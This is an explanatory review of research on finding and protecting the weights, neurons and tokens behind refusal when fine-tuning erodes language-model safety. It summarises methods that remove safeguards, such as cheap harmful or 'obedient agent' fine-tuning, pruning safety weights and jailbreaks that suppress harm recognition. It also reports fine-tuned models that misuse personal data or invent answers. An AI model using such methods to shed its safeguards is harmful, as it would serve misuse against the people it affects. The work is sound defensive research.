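# Selecting safety-critical knowledge in language models to protect against erosion

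## How safety training works and how later training weakens it

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, for example for malware or for help with a scam. A model learns to refuse the same way it learns grammar or arithmetic, through training that adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Further training changes the weights again and can weaken refusal, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Erosion is the loss of safety behaviour through training that follows safety training, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers are increasingly looking for the weights, neurons or layers on which refusal depends, in the hope that protecting them would stop the erosion.

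### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7b, a model that turns up often in this literature), and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for looking inside language models, a layer updates the stream x in two steps:

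- x_mid = x + attention(x)
- x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Because each step is an addition, researchers can break the final prediction into contributions from individual parts. Most methods for finding safety-critical parts rely on this breakdown.

The attention block moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then copies over a mix of information from those tokens' vectors, weighted by relevance. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on one token at a time. Its first weight matrix, a grid of learned numbers, compares the token's vector with thousands of patterns, and its second adds the outputs of the patterns that matched to the stream. Each pattern and its output form a neuron. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those that raise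 the probability of "press", "news" and "media" together. Many respond to several unrelated things, which can make it hard to find a neuron specific to refusal.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for finding safety-critical parts. One selects single weights, another selects whole layers, and a third selects "neurons", meaning any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in the attention block. "Component" is a convenient word for anything a method can select.

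### Pretraining, alignment and refusal

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that a base model is trained only to predict text, so it reproduces whatever patterns the text contained, including toxic ones.

Alignment training turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions but declines harmful requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. To teach refusal, developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that if these pairs make up about 5% of the training examples, that is often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

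A second stage trains the model on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of one small model built such pairs for safety. The rejected answer was whatever the model gave after supervised fine-tuning. For the chosen answer, the developers tried refusals written by people, then settled on refusals that the model produced when given a suitable instruction.

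*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes safety training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, instead of training it to either comply or refuse. In OpenAI's example, a question about lighting fireworks, the refusal-trained model o3 judged the request harmless and answered in full, while GPT-5 explained what it would not supply and gave only general guidance. Studies that search for safety-critical parts of a model mostly measure plain refusal because it is much easier to count, so their results may not carry over to models that answer in part.

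### Fine-tuning, LoRA and unlearning

Companies and hobbyists usually fine-tune an aligned model before using it, which means they continue training it on their own examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial service in which a provider aligns a model, trains it further on data a customer uploads, and hosts the result. Fine-tuning is benign if the data contain no harmful content, and harmful if they include harmful requests with compliant answers.

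Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Its objective makes the target answers in the new data more probable but does not reward the model for keeping its refusals.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an alternative to full fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, LoRA adjusts 65,536. This also limits the possible changes, since BA can alter the matrix's output along at most eight directions.

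Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest, but it too can disrupt refusal as a side effect.

### The finding of 2023

This line of work started with an observation by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested two aligned models, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories in the companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so half-compliant answers do not count.

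| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text), 1 pass | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

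The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. Qi and colleagues kept that prompt the same before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, this took five weight updates, whereas its safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. The "obedient agent" examples taught the model a new identity that always follows instructions. They contained nothing toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them.

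People had not expected the results in the last three rows. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary sets of instructions and answers that a well-meaning developer would use. The damage is much smaller than with harmful data, and it depends on the training settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse, while more passes over Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate somewhat, to 23.0% after five. The damage also varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

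Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for this erosion without deciding between them. The model may forget its alignment as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Alssum and colleagues adopt the first explanation and treat safety as an old task that the new one overwrites. They saw erosion after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment classification and code.

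Studies from 2026 still find this effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that aligned models went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering as many as 85.7% after training on 100 benign examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that the choice of benign examples matters. Supervised fine-tuning is not the only cause, since *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models also refused less after preference training and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. LoRA does not solve the problem either. It leaves the original weights W unchanged, but the model's answers come from W + BA, where BA is the trained update. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced the early loss of safety, but this protection weakened as the training data grew.

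### How researchers score safety

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. The term comes from research on attacks, but it is also used in studies of benign fine-tuning, where there may be no attacker. Someone or something has to judge which responses count as answers, and people are too slow and expensive to judge thousands of them.

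Refusal matching, the oldest shortcut, uses a script to look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a success for the attacker. Qi and colleagues ran this check alongside their GPT-4 judge on the same Alpaca-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of answers marked harmful was 44.55% with matching and 31.80% with the judge. When asked for a forum post promoting a betting strategy that cannot lose, the model wrote about responsible gambling, but the script marked the post harmful because it contained no stock phrase. The script also counted an answer that explained how to smuggle drugs onto a flight as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal".

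Most studies now use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and rates the answer. Judges can disagree with human raters and with each other. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 400 answers, the GPT-4 judge of 2023 reached a kappa of 0.79 with human raters when the only choices were harmful or not harmful, and 0.54 on the full five-point scale. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on about 563,000 answers and found an overall kappa of about 0.23. Judges that ask whether the model complied differed systematically from judges that check an answer against a list of harm types.

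*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automatic judging even less reliable. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, most of them produced by deliberate attacks, and rated only 1,437 harmful. Attacks that try thousands of variants are especially likely to produce these false positives, because with enough attempts one answer will fool the judge. Judges do better on easier material. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), four judges agreed with human raters at kappas between 0.74 and 0.94, and the main judge's few errors all overstated the number of harmful answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at spotting violence than bad financial advice.

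The basic finding does not depend on the choice of scorer. In the Alpaca experiment, the rate rose by 33 percentage points under refusal matching and by 26 under the judge. Small differences between two protection methods can depend on that choice, particularly if fine-tuning has changed the style of the answers and therefore the errors in scoring them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports its results under several judges for this reason.

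### Ablation, patching and probes

Three techniques recur in the search for safety-critical parts. The simplest is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the combination into "Prize". The completion fails when the head's output is set to zero, so the head was necessary. Many researchers substitute the component's average output instead, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual one fails. In one case, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

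Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. To find where a model handles the identity of a landmark, a researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP block, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output replacing that block's own. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the block carries information about the landmark. Because both prompts are English sentences about a location, patching does not identify parts that deal only with grammar or with geography in general.

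Copying activity from a working run into a broken one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from the broken run into the working one tests whether the part is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs two parts at once, breaking either one stops it, but when both are broken, restoring only one doesn't bring it back. To study erosion, the two runs can come from two models given the same harmful prompt. Guo and colleagues patch in this way between an aligned model and its fine-tuned copy.

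A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. For example, one could record the residual stream after layer 12 for a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless prompts, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new prompts. High accuracy would show that the information is present at layer 12, but not that the model uses it when it refuses, so Zhang and colleagues treat probes as a way to draw up a shortlist for ablation or patching.

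### Why anyone would select parts

Mixing refusals back into the new training data reduces erosion but doesn't eliminate it. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they added 500 safety examples to the data, the rate rose only to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

Selection could protect safety more directly. A developer who knew which components produce refusals could freeze them, so that training can't change them, and leave the rest free to learn the customer's task. Li and colleagues give this as a central reason for looking for such components. Freezing is worthwhile only if those components are few and the model can learn the new task without changing them.

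## What counts as safety-critical

A developer who wants to freeze the safety-critical parts of a model needs a rule for choosing them, but Li and colleagues found no consensus on what a safety region is. Researchers select different kinds of component and disagree about what makes one critical. Some look for parts that serve only safety, while others look for any part that safety depends on, even if it also does other things.

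### Three definitions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, look for the smallest set of weights that "only contribute to the model's safety". They use two datasets, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of ordinary instructions with answers. A weight qualifies if removing it changes the model's behaviour a lot on the harmful requests and little on the ordinary ones. In practice they rank the weights by importance on each dataset and subtract one list from the other:

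selection = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for utility)

The minus sign means that any weight on both lists drops out.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, call a weight more safety-critical the more an intervention on it affects safety. They measure safety with an expected value:

S(θ) = average of s(y) over harmful prompts x and the answers y that a model with weights θ gives to them

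Here s(y) is the probability, according to a judge model, that the answer is safe. The score estimates how much S would change if a given weight changed by a typical amount. It includes no penalty for utility, so a weight keeps its rank even if grammar or arithmetic also depends on it. Under this definition, weights can be more or less safety-critical, and the researcher chooses the cut-off, such as the top 1%.

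Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, object to treating alignment as one thing. They split it into skills, such as refusing harmful requests, medical accuracy and factual correctness. Each skill i has its own reference distribution D_i, a collection of prompts paired with ideal responses. The model's performance on the skill is

u_i(θ) = average of log π_θ(y|x) over pairs (x, y) from D_i

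where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The damage from fine-tuning is the drop in u_i. For each skill, the critical part is a small set of directions in the space of all weights, along which a small move changes the model's output probabilities most on that skill's prompts. One such direction can combine tiny changes to millions of weights, so it does not translate directly into a list of weights to freeze. Alignment as a whole fails when any critical skill drops too low. The definition supports a set of theorems about fine-tuning, which rest on the idealised assumption that the aligned model starts out optimal at every skill.

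### "Only for safety" and "needed for safety"

Wei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for five key steps to commit a fraud. The model has to identify the request for a list of steps, identify fraud as illegal and harmful, and compose a refusal. Suppose, unrealistically, that each job had its own weight. The weight that identifies requests for steps would also be used for recipes and repair manuals, so the "only for safety" rule would exclude it. The sensitivity rule would include it, because changing it can change how the model responds to the fraud request.

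A company then fine-tunes the model on recipes. This training is likely to change the weight for lists of steps but not the one that composes refusals. If the changed weight now makes the model answer every request for steps, the model explains how to commit the fraud, even though every weight in the "only for safety" selection is unchanged.

In real models, many of the weights that matter for safety also matter for general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores from Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. When they excluded weights that also scored high for general ability, they could remove less than 3% of the weights, push the attack success rate close to 100% and keep accuracy above 0.5. Excluding the shared weights suited their purpose, which was to explain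 how little separates an aligned model from an equally capable one without safeguards. It also guards against a measurement error, because they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model reduced to gibberish would have counted as unsafe.

Sensitivity is the better starting point for protection, because fine-tuning can do damage through any part whose change erodes safety. But freezing parts that also serve other abilities takes away weights that the new task may need. Freezing only the parts that serve safety alone would take away fewer of those weights, but there may be very few such parts. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that serve only safety in five models and found none. The directions that mattered most in alignment training amplified both useful and harmful learning.

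Besides sensitivity, a developer needs to know how far training on the new task will move each weight, because a weight that matters greatly for safety is in no danger if the task never moves it. Qi, Wu and colleagues use the statistical spread of the weights as a proxy for this movement, and they can compute the spread without seeing the customer's data. A developer who knows the task could measure the movement directly.

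### Recognising harm, leaning towards refusal, and refusing

The fraud request also helps to separate three things that people tend to lump together as "safety": whether the model's internal activity marks the request as harmful, whether the model is disposed to refuse what it marks as harmful, and whether it actually refuses.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes in language models. They recorded internal activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. The most informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, because harmfulness and refusal don't coincide in them. At the end of the instruction, activity grouped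 the requests by whether they were harmful, but at the end of the input it grouped them by whether the model refused.

They then added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Shifting the model's activity along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it along the refusal direction, which makes the model refuse harmless requests in normal use, generally did not change the answer.

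So the fraud request can go wrong in several ways:

- **Recognition fails.** The user dresses the request up as an exercise for bank staff. The model's activity no longer marks it as harmful, and the model answers as it would any harmless question. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, suppress the harm signal in this way.
- **The disposition fails.** The activity marks fraud as harmful, but this does not lead to a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern after fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests. The models complied, while the harm signal barely changed.
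- **Production fails.** The model leans towards refusing, but random sampling picks "Sure" as the first word and the rest of the answer follows from it. Or the model writes "I'm sorry, but" and then lists the five steps anyway.

The distinction between disposition and production is less well established than the one between recognition and refusal. In the comments on a LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model saying "No" is answering the added question, whereas a model that was truly refusing would decline to answer it. The person who replied conceded that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words typical of refusals, and left open whether models represent declining itself.

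A method that compares activity on harmful and harmless prompts may pick out the parts of a model that recognise harm and miss the parts that turn recognition into refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head of Llama-2-7b-Chat, and more than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the best-scoring probes weakened safety less than removing weights chosen by subtraction, when both caused the same loss of ordinary accuracy. Protecting the parts that recognise harm could also be unnecessary, since Zhao and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning leaves recognition intact while refusal disappears.

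### What refusal leaves out

Most studies in this field measure only refusal, and some count only refusal phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses two scores, one for whether an answer contains a stock refusal phrase and another for whether a separate model finds harmful content in it. The second score catches answers that apologise and then give harmful instructions anyway, but both scores still cover only answers to harmful requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reasonably argues that finding the parts of a model behind refusal suggests that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

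Privacy is the clearest example of what safety tests can miss. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on empathetic conversations and on customer-support exchanges, neither containing anything malicious. They tested whether the models could tell when sharing a user's personal details was appropriate, and accuracy fell by 17% to 24% relative to the original models. On AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out plainly malicious tasks, scores changed by at most 2%. A developer who ran only AgentHarm would have concluded that fine-tuning had done no harm.

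A controlled experiment in the same paper suggests that the cause is training on conversations in which the assistant uses personal data without asking. Goel and colleagues generated two versions of 3,000 office-assistant conversations. The assistant used the user's emails and files on its own initiative in the first version and asked first in the second. Training on the first version cut privacy accuracy by 70% on average across the models tested, while training on the second cut it by less than 1.5%.

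Honesty can also erode. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning often makes models invent answers to questions they previously admitted they could not answer. Its proposed repair selects neurons that matter for honesty but little for the new task, then restores those that training disturbed most. Wei and colleagues use the same subtraction for a different skill. Refusal rates also don't capture changes of character, such as the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that counting refusals doesn't measure whether a model acting on a user's behalf stays within the authority it was given.

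Springer and colleagues' definition suits this variety best. A region computed from refusals may not include the parts of the model behind privacy or honesty, so a developer needs a separate identification dataset for each skill they want to keep.

### Tests for a selection

Under any definition of safety-critical knowledge, a selection is a hypothesis about the model that researchers can test in several ways. Li and colleagues drew on research into editing models' factual knowledge to propose three criteria: reliability, locality and convergent identifiability.

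| Test | What a selection has to show |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing it removes the behaviour |
| Sufficiency | Supplying it produces the behaviour |
| Specificity | Comparable parts chosen at random do not have the same effect |
| Reliability | Changing or constraining it changes how the model responds to safety-related questions |
| Locality | Doing so leaves unrelated abilities alone |
| Convergent identifiability | Different identification datasets lead to the same selection |
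| Protective value | Guarding it during later training keeps the behaviour |

Most studies run only some of these tests. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, are unusually explicit about which ones they chose. They set selected rows of a model's weight matrices to zero and found that this was enough to make it refuse hateful and criminal requests. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer did not have this effect. They therefore claim sufficiency and specificity. They expressly do not claim necessity or uniqueness, because two selection methods picked largely different rows and both produced refusals. They also found that the methods with the most stable rankings could be among the worst at finding rows that matter. Agreement between datasets, which convergent identifiability requires, therefore does not prove that a selection is right.

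Locality is an awkward criterion for choosing what to protect. If it is tested by ablation, any part that safety shares with ordinary abilities fails, so locality reintroduces the "only for safety" definition. Reliability is ambiguous because it covers both ablating a selection and freezing it during harmful fine-tuning, and the two tests can give different results. Wei and colleagues destroyed refusal by removing the weights they selected, but freezing safety-critical weights mostly failed to preserve it. Other researchers have reported success with freezing.

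Protective value matters most to a developer, but necessity does not guarantee it. Suppose a weight matrix W turns an incoming vector h into Wh, and the model needs W to refuse. Even if W is frozen, training can still change the earlier layers that produce h, which changes Wh. Training can also create a way for the model to comply that bypasses W, which is the explanation Wei and colleagues favour.

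### Where a fact is and where to change it

Research on factual knowledge gives a further reason to test protection directly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the best place to change a fact in a model is the place that carries it. The study used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly. In the paper's example, a model completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, giving "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activity back into a few layers at a time, and the layers that restore the answer are the ones that carry the fact.

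Next they edited the facts, for instance to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a small change to a single MLP layer. Edits were generally no more successful in the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

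ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. But tracing also explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods, or erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the running total. On their reading, tracing shows where information travels, not where to intervene.

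This evidence comes from short factual prompts, and refusal may behave differently. But fine-tuning also edits the model, even though it isn't aimed at refusal. If a change in one layer can override a fact carried by other layers, fine-tuning could plausibly override refusal by changing weights outside the region that an ablation identified.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, a behaviour closer to refusal. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. A simple intervention made the model more truthful at these heads than at random ones, so the effect seemed specific to the chosen heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 single heads picked at random. For five of them, editing that head alone worked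 as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes. Random heads can therefore do worse than chosen ones simply because the intervention is too weak, and fine-tuning is a strong intervention because it optimises its changes over many steps.

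## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

To see what fine-tuning has changed, researchers compare an aligned model with its fine-tuned copy. The copy starts from the aligned model's weights, so any difference in how the two process the same prompt comes from fine-tuning. Researchers can compare the models' answers, token probabilities, or layer activations.

### A hundred ordinary examples

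Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca. They made five passes through the examples in batches of 20, for a total of 25 weight updates. Before and after fine-tuning, they evaluated the model on ordinary tests and on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments.

| Test | Before | After 100 examples |
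|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (ASR, lower is safer) | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 83.7 | 75.3 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| MUSE-News (knowledge of news articles) | 46.2 | 39.8 |

The starting scores for SciQ and MUSE-News come from copies of the model that Guo and colleagues had first trained on those tasks. This makes the comparison fairer, because the model learned refusal late too.

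Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the collapse. A copy trained on 256 additional refusal examples went from 0% to 85.7%, and one trained on about 10,000 went from 0% to 59.6%. A copy aligned with DPO reached 67.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, went from 7.3% to 63.6% after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is far more fragile than knowledge. Their results support this, but the difference is smaller than it looks. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and the fall from 68.6% to 55.0% removes nearly a third of the model's score above chance, a large loss from only 100 general instructions. ASR and accuracy also respond differently to the same amount of change in the model. If a model is only slightly more likely to open with "I" than with "Sure", a small shift in the probabilities of those two tokens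 can turn a refusal into a full answer. If many harmful prompts are this close to being answered, a small change in the model can raise ASR sharply.

LoRA protects refusal early on. After the same 100 examples, the ASR was 2.4% and MMLU was 68.2%, but the ASR reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

Benign erosion is worse when the data include examples that change the weights the same way harmful examples would, but it also happens without them. To test the popular explanation that a few such examples cause the erosion, Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely the weight change each one produces resembles the change that harmful data produce. Training on the 100 least similar examples still gave an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. With a second ranking method, the least similar 100 gave 66.7%.

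### Fast recovery

Further training can restore refusal as quickly as fine-tuning removes it. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to 0%. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues also tried starting every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and letting the model continue, which changes no weights. This cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000.

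Ten examples cannot cover everything a model should refuse, so if they restore refusal across all the categories in HEx-PHI, the model presumably still had most of what it needed to refuse. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to recognize harm intact but disrupts the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

But whatever survived fine-tuning may not have come from safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested refusal phrases on base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI instructions. The rate fell to 14.4% when its answers had to start with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Refusing is the natural way to continue such a sentence, and a model can learn that from ordinary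 text. Testing with these phrases therefore cannot distinguish a damaged aligned model from one that was never aligned.

The ten-example result needs a similar control, in which a base model is trained on the same ten examples. If the base model learned to refuse just as fast, fast recovery would not be evidence that anything remained from safety training. An ASR of 0% could also come from a model that now refuses too much. Most scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed during recovery, although BoolQ fell by more than ten points in one case. However, none of these benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

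In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one safety example, a two-sentence refusal to answer a question about bypassing security checks. They first trained three aligned models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on the single refusal for ten passes.

| Model | Original ASR | After harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
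| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

Each model ended somewhat below its original rate, and the order of the three stayed the same. This is some evidence that the example restored an earlier state. If it had newly taught the models to refuse, there would be no obvious reason for Mistral to end near its original, more permissive level. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the example from 256 candidates with an algorithm that rewards a return to the original model's responses to harmful prompts.

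They also offer a different explanation for the speed. Training on safety examples changes the weights mostly along a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the changes from training on harmful examples. Training on one refusal could therefore push the weights back toward their earlier values, whether or not the damaged model still contained much knowledge about what to refuse.

### Differences token by token

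Probabilities give a finer picture than answers. Researchers give two models the same request and the same beginning of an answer, then compare the probability each assigns to every possible next token. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities. The result is zero if these are identical, and large if one model assigns a high probability to a token that the other assigns a probability near zero. Repeating the calculation at each position shows where in an answer the models differ.

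In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models in this way, using harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. The models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The researchers called this shallow safety alignment, because safety training had mainly taught the models how to begin their responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to these instructions. When the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model's continuation was harmful in 51.5% of cases.

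Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the probabilities of the early tokens most. The ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. So the researchers designed a training objective that lets every weight change but strongly discourages changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. After training on dialogue summaries, the ASR was 3.2% with this constraint and 23.4% without it, with almost no loss in summary quality. On school mathematics, accuracy after training was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

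In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with the original and with a copy they had deliberately made harmful. The fine-tuned model had moved furthest towards the harmful copy in its first few tokens, but it had also moved at later positions, such as the seventh token. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of training made the model safer but worse at the new task, because those tokens also matter for the task.

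They therefore select individual tokens in the training data, wherever these occur, with the score

score = loss under a task-trained model − loss under the harmful copy

The loss on a token is high when the model assigns it a low probability. A token gets a high score when the harmful copy assigns it a high probability and the task-trained model assigns it a low one. The method excludes the highest-scoring tokens from training.

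*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to weak training signals at later positions. At each step of generation, its remedy penalises tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. This keeps the two models' predictions different throughout the answer.

### Protecting fifty tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, select words from the vocabulary instead of positions in an answer. Their method, PACT, gives each token v the score

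d(v) = average of [p_aligned(v) − p_base(v)]

over a set of harmful prompts and all positions in the aligned model's responses. The 50 tokens with the highest scores become the "safety tokens". For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "Such" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

The list probably reflects both refusal and the general style of a chat assistant. An aligned model may well use "I" and "assistant" more than its base model in harmless conversations too. Scoring the same tokens on harmless prompts would help separate the two.

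Wang and colleagues tested the selection by changing the tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 148.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | ASR with 50 safety tokens | ASR with 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to their logits | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block them completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

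Boosting the chosen tokens nearly eliminated harmful answers, and boosting random ones did not, so the selection passes tests of sufficiency and specificity. The evidence for necessity is much weaker. Blocking all 50 tokens raised the ASR by only eight points, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that safety depends strongly on these tokens. Boosting words such as "cannot" at every step may also have produced broken text that the judge counted as safe.

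During fine-tuning, PACT penalises the model for drifting away from the aligned original on the safety tokens:

total loss = ordinary loss + 3 × weighted KL divergence on the safety tokens

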